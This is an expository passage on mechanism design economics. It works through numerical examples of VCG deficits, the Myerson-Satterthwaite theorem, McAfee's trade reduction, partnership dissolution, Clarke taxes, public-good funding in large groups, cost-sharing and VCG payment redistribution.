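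In the uniform case, charging each trader an entry fee of 1/12 would cover the deficit on average. But a buyer with value v expects a VCG profit of only v²/2, which is less than 1/12 if v is below about 0.41. Such a buyer would refuse to take part, and so would a seller with a cost above about 0.59. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that an earlier mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet is efficient without a subsidy, but some traders who know their own values may expect to lose by joining.

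### The best rule without a subsidy

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to be given up, and virtual values show which ones. In the uniform case, the buyer's virtual value is 2v − 1 and the seller's virtual cost is 2c. On average, a mechanism can collect at most the expected value of (2v − 1) − 2c over the trades it arranges. To break even, the average difference between v and c in those trades must therefore be at least 1/2, but under efficient trade it is only 1/3.

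Dropping the trades with the smallest gains raises the average gain per trade while losing the least total gain. If trade takes place only when v exceeds c by at least g, the average is g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4. Trade then happens with probability 9/32, so the expected gain is 9/64, or 84% of the 1/6 that efficient trade produces.

A bargaining game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson produces exactly this outcome. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the seller names 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer names 2v/3 + 1/12. If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 0.3, the buyer names about 0.68, the seller names 0.45, and they trade at about 0.57. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, they fail to trade.

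The table compares this rule with VCG, with a fixed price of 1/2 that each trader can accept or refuse, and with the rule that earns the most for a broker.

| Rule | When trade takes place | Expected gain | Share of efficient gain | Operator's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | v is above c | 1/6 | 100% | −1/6 |
| Best balanced rule | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | 0 |
| Fixed price | v is at least 1/2 and c is at most 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% | 0 |
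| Broker's best rule | v exceeds c by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% | 1/24 |

The fixed price is truthful in the strong sense, whereas the best balanced rule satisfies only the Bayesian requirement. The best balanced rule loses 16% of the gain from efficient trade, which is small compared with the subsidy needed to recover it. A government would have to spend 1/6 on average to raise the expected gain by 5/192, or about 0.026.

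### What shrinks the subsidy

Efficient trade needs no subsidy if the traders' possible values don't overlap. If the seller's cost is at most 4 and the buyer's value is at least 5, both will always accept a price of 4.50. The subsidy also gets smaller as the overlap shrinks. Suppose the seller's cost is uniform from 0 to 1 and the buyer's value is uniform from 0.9 to 1.9. Efficient trade then needs a subsidy of at least about 0.09, which is only 10% of the expected gain from trade. A fixed price of 0.95 would achieve 95% of that gain with no subsidy.

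Gaps in the possible values can also allow efficient trade without a subsidy. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. But the theorem applies again if there is positive density, however small, on all costs from 1 to 4 and all values from 0 to 3.

If one seller faces b buyers and all values are uniform from 0 to 1, adding buyers reduces the subsidy without removing it. The smallest subsidy is 2/(b + 1) of the expected gain, so it falls from the whole gain with one buyer to two-thirds with two and one-fifth with nine. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a result that several buyers can make fully efficient trade possible when buyers' and sellers' values follow certain different distributions.

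The same paper, Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014), also questions the assumption about money. It assumes instead that the item is a normal good, one that people will pay more for as they get richer. Efficient trade is then possible if the traders' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

Matsushima (2011), in *Efficient Combinatorial Exchanges*, gives a test for any number of traders and items, including items that the organiser supplies. Matsushima checks whether the participants can divide the total value among themselves, leaving nothing for the organiser, so that no group of all but one of them could do better on its own. The set of all such divisions is called the *marginal core*. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston developed a closely related test.

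In such a division, no participant can get more than their marginal contribution. Such a division therefore exists only if the marginal contributions add up to at least the total value, which is also when VCG leaves the organiser with no revenue or a deficit. In the market with four buyers and four sellers, the marginal contributions add up to 18 and the total gain is 15, so the organiser has a deficit of 3. In an ordinary auction, the bidders' marginal contributions never add up to more than the total value, so the seller cannot lose money.

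Matsushima proves that, when the marginal core is non-empty, every efficient mechanism with voluntary participation runs an expected deficit. The result requires that each participant might have values that make it efficient for them to keep exactly what they started with, whatever the others' values are. With one buyer and one seller, the deficit then equals the entire expected gain from trade. The example with values from 0.9 to 1.9 doesn't meet this requirement, because even a buyer with a value of 0.9 should buy from most sellers. The deficit in that example is therefore smaller.

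### Shared ownership

Partners who each own part of an asset don't meet Matsushima's requirement either. An efficient allocation gives the whole asset to one of them, so no partner keeps just its original share. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) showed that shared ownership can remove the need for a subsidy. They assume the partners' values are independent and come from the same distribution. Equal partners can then always transfer the asset efficiently with a balanced budget, but a single owner never can, however many buyers there are.

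A seller always wants to overstate its value, and a buyer always wants to understate its own. A partner in a jointly owned asset, however, does not know whether it will buy or sell. If it exaggerates its value to get a better price for its share, it may end up buying the other shares at that price. The mechanism therefore does not have to pay partners as much to report truthfully.

Cramton and colleagues describe a bidding game that works whenever an efficient balanced mechanism exists. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. If values are uniform from 0 to 1, each partner bids half the square of its value in equilibrium. Partners with values of 0.8 and 0.4 bid 0.32 and 0.08, so the first pays 0.24 for the second's half. The first partner's gain from owning the asset, net of the payment, is 0.56, compared with 0.40 from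 its original half. The second receives 0.24 for a half it valued at 0.20.

Partners are willing to take part because they gain on average, though they can lose in a particular case. If the first partner's value were 0.5, it would pay only 0.045, and the second would have done better to keep its half. But before the bidding, a partner with a value of 0.4 expects about 0.247 from taking part, compared with 0.20 from staying out.

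Shares don't have to be equal, because side payments before the bidding can compensate a larger owner. With two partners and uniform values, an efficient balanced mechanism exists if the squares of their shares add up to at most 2/3, so the larger share can be as high as 79%. With 200 partners, the largest share can be as high as 88%.

Cramton and colleagues had in mind the FCC's plan to give out cellular telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owned 1/n of a licence. The applicants could have pooled their chances and used the bidding game to give the licence to whoever valued it most. The lottery would instead create a single owner, who might not resell efficiently.

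*Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently* (Yenmez, 2012) found a similar pattern with several different goods and agents who each want one. Trade can be efficient without a subsidy when the agents hold equal shares in every good, but not when each good has a separate owner.

### McAfee's rule: give up one trade

When a market has many buyers and sellers, it can avoid a deficit by giving up at most one trade. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, proposed a truthful rule that does this without any knowledge of how values are distributed. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, describe it as follows:

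1. Rank the buyers from the highest value down and the sellers from the lowest cost up. Let k be the number of efficient trades.
2. Average the value of the next buyer and the cost of the next seller after those k pairs. If both the kth buyer and the kth seller would accept this price, all k trades take place at it.
3. Otherwise, cancel the kth trade. The remaining buyers pay the kth buyer's value, and the remaining sellers receive the kth seller's cost.

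In the market with buyers at 10, 8, 6 and 2 and sellers at 1, 3, 5 and 7, k is 3. The average of 2 and 7 is 4.50, a price the seller with a cost of 5 would refuse, so the rule cancels the trade between that seller and the buyer with a value of 6. The table compares the result with those of VCG and SBBA, a variant by Segal-Halevi and colleagues.

| | VCG | McAfee's rule | SBBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 3 | 2 | 2 |
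| Price each buyer pays | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Price each seller receives | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Total gain | 15 | 14 | 12 on average |
| Operator's profit | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Traders' combined profit | 18 | 12 | 12 on average |

The cancelled seller can't gain by lying. If it reported a cost of 4, all three trades would go ahead at 4.50, and it would sell at a loss. If the fourth buyer's value were 4 instead of 2, the average would be 5.50, and all three trades would go ahead at that price with a balanced budget.

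Because the cancelled trade is the least valuable, the market keeps at least 1 − 1/k of the total gain. In simulations with values spread between 1 and 1,000, *Strongly Budget Balanced Auctions for Multi-Sided Markets* (2019) found that McAfee's rule lost about half a trade on average. This fits McAfee's finding that the rule achieves the full gain about half the time.

The guarantee ensures nothing when only one trade is efficient. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) points this out for a simpler version that always cancels the last trade. McAfee's rule also never trades when there is only one buyer and one seller.

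The operator may also keep most of the gain. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 100 and a fourth at 99, while three sellers have a cost of 0 and a fourth has a cost of 1. McAfee's rule arranges three trades, with buyers paying 99 and sellers receiving 1. The operator keeps 294 of the 300 gained from these trades, and the six traders share 6. Segal-Halevi and colleagues warn that traders might leave a stock exchange run this way for another.

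SBBA uses a single price, the lower of the kth buyer's value and the next seller's cost. If this leaves one more seller than buyers, a lottery decides which of the k sellers does not trade. In this example the price is 99, and the traders keep the whole expected gain of 299.25, although nearly all of it goes to the sellers. The guarantee of 1 − 1/k holds only on average, because the lottery may exclude a seller with a low cost.

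Another remedy is to choose at random between VCG and trade reduction. In the market with a VCG deficit of 3 and a trade-reduction profit of 2, the operator would break even on average by using VCG 40% of the time. But the operator has to set the probability before seeing the reports, so it needs to know how values are distributed.

With enough traders, these losses become small. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Gresik and Satterthwaite that six traders on each side, with uniformly distributed values, can secure 99.31% of the gains. Full efficiency without a subsidy is possible with just two traders on each side if each trader can buy or sell several units and each buyer can use all the units on sale.

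### How much of the gain is safe

The uniform case loses 16% of the gain, but other distributions can lose more. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best balanced mechanism secures at least half of the efficient expected gain if the two values are independent and the expected gain is finite. They also proved that no higher share can be guaranteed in general. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 31.7% and 73.6%.

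The proof gives each dollar of budget surplus a weight α. For every α, Liu and colleagues construct a trading rule whose expected gain, plus α times its expected surplus, is at least half the efficient gain. The rule may run a deficit, but because one exists for every α, a standard duality argument shows that some rule without a deficit also achieves at least half the efficient gain.

In the worst-case examples, the seller's cost has some chance of being exactly 0, and the buyer's value has some chance of being exactly 1. A mechanism can collect a surplus only when the cost is 0 and the value is 1. The best mechanism spends this surplus on trades where only one of these is true. It can't afford any trade between a seller and buyer who both have intermediate values, though such trades account for almost half of the possible gain.

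According to Liu and colleagues, a follow-up result in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (2026) raises the guarantee to about 72.5% if the buyer's value is bounded and its hazard rate, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), never falls as v rises. The uniform distribution meets both conditions.

The guarantee of one half also holds in larger markets. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) proves it for markets in which each trader makes at most one trade, and *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends it to traders who have different values for different trades.

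The best mechanism depends on the distributions, so its designer has to know them. A simpler method is to toss a coin to decide which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the uniform case, this secures 75% of the gain, the same as a fixed price of 1/2. In 2022, Deng and colleagues proved that it always secures at least 12%, and results from 2026 raised this guarantee to about 37%. For some distributions, it secures no more than about 44%.

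Requiring truthfulness in the strong sense sacrifices far more of the gain from trade. Any such mechanism with a balanced budget amounts to a fixed price, possibly chosen at random. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a suitable fixed price secures at least half the gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Without a condition like this, no fixed share of the gain can be guaranteed, because the gain may be spread over many pairs of costs and values that need different prices.

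Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, found that the traders can sometimes do better if the mechanism charges the buyer more than it pays the seller and keeps the difference. Suppose trade is worthwhile both when the cost is 0 and the value is 5, and when the cost is 6 and the value is 11. No single price works in both cases, so a random price can produce trade with an average probability of at most 1/2. By keeping money in these two cases, a mechanism can trade with a probability of 11/12 in each. It then always trades when the cost is 0 and the value is 11, and breaks even there:

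- With a probability of 11/12, the buyer pays 5 and the seller receives 6, for an expected loss of 11/12.
- With a probability of 1/12, the buyer pays 11 and the seller receives nothing, for an expected profit of 11/12.

Babaioff and colleagues link many such steps to construct cases in which the traders' combined profit is arbitrarily many times higher than under any fixed price, even after subtracting the money the mechanism keeps. But each step requires a higher probability of trade than the last, and no probability can exceed 1. They prove that even these mechanisms can't guarantee any fixed share of the efficient gain.

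The figures are much higher as a share of *total value*, which includes the item's value to a seller who keeps it. With independent values, the best fixed price always secures about 73.8% of the efficient total. A mechanism that is truthful in the strong sense for only one trader can guarantee 74.6%, and the best balanced Bayesian mechanism guarantees about 88.8%. This share can be high even when no trade happens. If a seller with a cost of 9 keeps an item that a buyer values at 10, the outcome has 90% of the possible value but none of the gain from trade.

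## Paying for a shared project: charges that fall short, and money that must be thrown away

Three neighbours are deciding whether to build a road that costs 100. Each values the road at 60, so its total value is 180 and building it is efficient. But no neighbour is pivotal, because the other two together value it at 120, which is more than the cost. VCG therefore builds the road and collects nothing.

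When a project goes ahead, each person pays the amount by which the others' values fall short of the cost:

payment = max(0, cost − total value to the others)

If neighbours A, B and C value the road at 60, 30 and 30, A pays 100 − (30 + 30) = 40, and B and C each pay 100 − (60 + 30) = 10. These charges raise 60, so the project needs a subsidy of 40. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-licence auction, with the road's cost in place of bidder 1's offer.

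VCG payments cover the project's cost only if total value exactly equals the cost or one person holds all the value. If s is total value minus cost, someone with value v pays v − s, or nothing if v is less than s.

- If s is zero, everyone pays their full value, and the payments add up to the cost.
- If s is positive and at least two people pay, each gets a discount of s. They pay at most the total value minus 2s, which is s less than the cost.
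- If s is positive and only one person pays, the payment is v − s. This equals the cost only if v is the whole total value.
- If nobody pays, VCG collects nothing.

If there are two people and neither values the project enough to justify it alone, the deficit equals the whole gain from the project, as it does with one buyer and one seller. If people could value the project at zero, no other truthful, efficient and voluntary mechanism can collect more.

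### Clarke's tax

Edward Clarke's scheme removes the deficit by making participation compulsory. If the project goes ahead, everyone pays an equal share of the cost. The scheme applies the VCG formula to each person's gain or loss after paying that share, so pivotal people also pay a tax.

When the road is worth 60 to each neighbour, each pays 33.33 and nobody pays a tax, so the budget balances. The table shows the result for values of 60, 30 and 30.

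| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the road | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of the cost | 33.33 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Tax | 6.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit | 20 | −3.33 | −3.33 |

Without A, the other two would not build the road, because each would lose 3.33 from it. A therefore pays a tax equal to their combined loss. The scheme collects 106.67, which more than covers the cost, but B and C would have been better off without the road.

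People can also owe the tax for stopping a project. Suppose the three values are 80, 10 and 5. The total is 95, so the road doesn't go ahead. But without the neighbour who values it at 10, the other two would have gained 18.33 from building it, so that neighbour owes 18.33. The neighbour with a value of 5 owes 23.33 for the same reason, so the scheme collects 41.67 in total even though the road isn't built.

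### Why the group cannot keep the tax

In the example with A, B and C, the group has to give A's tax to an outsider or destroy it to keep reports truthful. Splitting the tax between B and C would seem fair, since it exactly covers their losses, but B could then gain by reporting a value of 15 instead of 30. The road would still go ahead, A's tax would rise from 6.67 to 21.67, and B's half would rise from 3.33 to 10.83.

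Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that this problem is unavoidable. In general, no truthful and efficient mechanism balances its budget, even if it can force people to take part. A case with two people and a project costing 100 shows why:

1. In any truthful and efficient mechanism, each person's profit is the total gain W minus a term that depends only on the other person's report.
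2. If the budget balances, the two profits add up to W. W must therefore equal the sum of the two subtracted terms, one of which depends only on the first report and the other only on the second.
3. Suppose each value can be anything from 0 to 100. Adding W for the case where both values are 100 to W for the case where both are 0 must then give the same total as adding W for the two cases where one value is 100 and the other is 0. Both sums contain the same four terms.
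4. But W is 100 when both values are 100, and 0 in the other three cases. The sums are 100 and 0, so the budget cannot always balance.

The mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoids this result because it meets only the Bayesian requirement.

The tax usually matters less in large groups. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, cite earlier proofs that expected tax revenue approaches zero as the population grows if the project is costless. A costly project can be treated the same way if its cost is split equally in advance, because people then report only their net gains or losses. If the average person clearly gains or clearly loses, one report hardly ever changes a large group's decision. Similarly, *Public Good Provision in a Large Economy* finds that equal cost shares produce the efficient decision when the population is so large that no individual can affect it, provided that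 people can't opt out.

### Why larger groups make voluntary funding harder

If people can opt out, a larger group can make matters much worse. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person's value is private and independent of the others'. They proved that, under mild further conditions, the probability of an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the group grows. Xi and Xie describe the cost in this setting as rising in proportion to the number of people.

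Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the project costs 0.4 per person. The average value is 0.5, so a large group should almost always build the project. The last column gives the highest probability of building it that any voluntary mechanism can achieve without a subsidy, even under the Bayesian requirement.

| People | Cost | Project is efficient | Project can go ahead |
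|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 68% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 77.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 4 | 86% | 3.4% |

These figures come from virtual values, which here are 2v − 1. With ten people, total virtual value must average at least 4 when the project goes ahead, so total actual value must average at least 7. The group can meet this requirement only by rejecting the project whenever total value is below about 6.66, even though any total above 4 would justify it.

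Adding traders to a market has the opposite effect. A buyer who offers too little for an item doesn't get it, and the others trade without that buyer. But someone who understates the value of a road can still use it once it is built. In a large group, one person's report is unlikely to change whether the road is built, so people who value it highly have little reason to pay more than people who value it less.

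Xi and Xie show that the most a voluntary mechanism can collect grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of people. In the example above, that maximum averages about 2.3 from 100 people and 23 from 10,000, although the project is worth about 5,000 to the larger group. If the cost grows faster than the square root, the probability that the project is built falls to zero as the group grows.

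If the cost grows more slowly, a truthful mechanism can cover it on average and still achieve nearly all of the efficient gain. Xi and Xie's mechanism builds the project unless total reported value falls well below its expected level, and charges each person the lowest value they could have reported without stopping it. The designer needs to know only the average value. Hellwig had already found in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (2003) that large groups can come close to the efficient level of provision when the cost doesn't depend on group size, as long as the efficient level is bounded.

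A guaranteed minimum value also solves the problem. If everyone's value were certain to be at least 0.4, the group could charge each person 0.4 and always build. Without such a guarantee, a cautious designer may do very badly. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) studies a profit-maximising firm that gives priority to the cases in which it earns least, when each person has either a high or a low value. As the group grows and the cost per person stays the same, the firm is likely to provide the good only when nearly everyone has a high value.

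### Covering the cost by shutting people out

A group has more options if it can exclude people who don't pay, as a toll road or a private park can. Suppose the project in the last example cost 0.2 per person instead of 0.4. Without exclusion, a large group would still almost never build it. But with a fee of about 0.28, 72% of people would pay, and their fees would cover the cost. The group would keep about 87% of the efficient gain, losing only what the project would have been worth to the people who stayed out.

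*Cost-sharing mechanisms* use exclusion without requiring any knowledge of how values are distributed. Most belong to a family named after the economist Hervé Moulin. In the simplest version, the mechanism offers everyone an equal share of the cost. Anyone who refuses drops out, and the mechanism offers the others a larger share. This continues until everyone who remains accepts.

The mechanism is truthful because the price never falls as people leave. Staying in at a price above one's value can only lead to a loss, and leaving before the price reaches that value gives up a possible profit. The mechanism also always covers the cost and never charges anyone more than they agreed to pay.

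However, it can reject valuable projects. When A, B and C value the road at 60, 30 and 30, B and C refuse to pay 33.33 each. A then refuses to pay the full 100, and the group loses a gain of 20. If the values are 99, 49 and 33, C refuses to pay 33.33, B then refuses to pay 50, and A refuses to pay 100, so the group loses a gain of 81.

This is close to the worst possible case. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, measure the loss as a multiple of what the efficient outcome costs. If that outcome serves k people, the loss is at most

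(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) × cost

With three people this is 83.3% of the cost, and with ten it is 193%. Moulin and Scott Shenker proved an equivalent result earlier. The result applies to the *Shapley mechanism*, which charges equal shares when the project has a single fixed cost. More generally, it holds whenever adding a person to a larger group raises the cost by no more than adding them to a smaller group. For some problems of this kind, no other Moulin mechanism that exactly covers the cost has a better guarantee.

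The guarantees are weaker for harder problems, such as connecting customers to a server through a network. The best Moulin mechanisms can lose a multiple of the cost that grows like (log k)², even if they are allowed to charge up to twice the cost.

No truthful mechanism that covers its costs can guarantee any fixed share of the efficient gain, so Roughgarden and Sundararajan express the loss as a multiple of cost. The difficult cases are projects worth only slightly more than they cost. If three people together value a project at three times its cost or more, the Shapley mechanism achieves at least 58% of the gain.

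### Groups with no seller

In an ordinary auction, the seller keeps the VCG revenue, so it isn't wasted. But sometimes the bidders are also the owners, as when friends share a computer that only one of them can use each day. They could use VCG to choose the user, but they would then have to get rid of the winner's payment, so the more revenue VCG raised, the more the group would lose.

In the lecture *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Guo (2009) gives an example with three people who bid 4, 3 and 2. The highest bidder wins and pays 3. Returning 1 to each person would spoil the incentive to bid truthfully, because the person with a value of 3 could bid 3.9, which would raise the winner's payment to 3.9, and receive 1.3 instead of 1.

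Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo proposed rebates that avoid this. Each person receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the other people, where n is the size of the group. In the example, the bidders of 4 and 3 receive 2/3 each, and the bidder of 2 receives 1. Nobody can change their own rebate by changing their bid. The total can't exceed the VCG payment, because no rebate is more than a third of it. The group gets back 2.33 of the 3 and wastes 0.67.

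Guo and Conitzer (2009), in the paper of the same name, and Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, independently found the rebate with the best worst-case guarantee. For one item and n people, it wastes at most this share of VCG revenue:

(n − 1) / (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

| People | Bailey-Cavallo rebates return at least | Best rebates return at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
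| 4 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 11/15 |
| 10 | 80% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 90% | 99.996% |

With five people, the best rebate is 11/45 of the second-highest bid among the others, minus 1/9 of the third-highest, plus 1/15 of the fourth-highest. It can return less than the Bailey-Cavallo rebates, though. For bids of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, it returns 2.47 and they return 2.60. With two people, no rebate can improve on plain VCG.

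Moulin questions whether waste should be measured as a share of VCG revenue, since that revenue may be tiny compared with what the item is worth. He measures waste against total value instead. Both measures lead to the same rebates for one item, but for several items the rebates depend on which measure is used.

Suppose three people share two identical parking spaces and each wants at most one. If all three value a space at 10, VCG charges the two winners 10 each, and throwing that money away wastes the entire value of 20. Moulin proves that no rebate can improve this worst case if participation is voluntary. If participation is compulsory, the best rebate limits the waste to 40% of total value. But under that rebate, if the values are 10, 0 and 0, the two people with no use for a space must each pay 2.

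Moulin also describes a way to avoid wasting money by giving up efficiency. The group gives one space to an arbitrary member, who sells the other space to one of the remaining two and keeps the money. This method is truthful and voluntary, and the budget always balances. The group loses at most half of the total value, and it loses that much when the chosen member has no use for a space and the other two value one equally.

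Guo and Conitzer found that in package auctions where an extra unit can be worth more than the one before, no rebate rule can guarantee to return more money to bidders than plain VCG, which returns none. The two-licence auction suggests why. Bidder 3's rebate can't depend on its own bid, but bidder 3 could bid 2 billion dollars, which would reduce revenue to zero and leave nothing to pay the rebate from.

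For public projects with Clarke's equal cost shares, the best rebate is harder to find. The decision depends on everyone's total value, so nobody's rebate can use the exact total. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) measures the share of the highest possible total value that the group keeps, counting the unspent money when the project doesn't go ahead. With three people, the best rebate guarantees two-thirds of that value. Researchers know the exact optimum only for groups of up to five.

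Guo proves that the guaranteed share can approach 100% as the group grows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which Guo rewrote. The mechanism estimates how far the total falls short of the cost. For each person, it replaces their report with each of the others' reports in turn and averages the results. It then estimates the error in that estimate, then the remaining error, and so on. A small extra charge prevents a deficit. The guarantee improves so slowly that it is informative only for groups of thousands, and the mechanism doesn't ensure that everyone gains from taking part.
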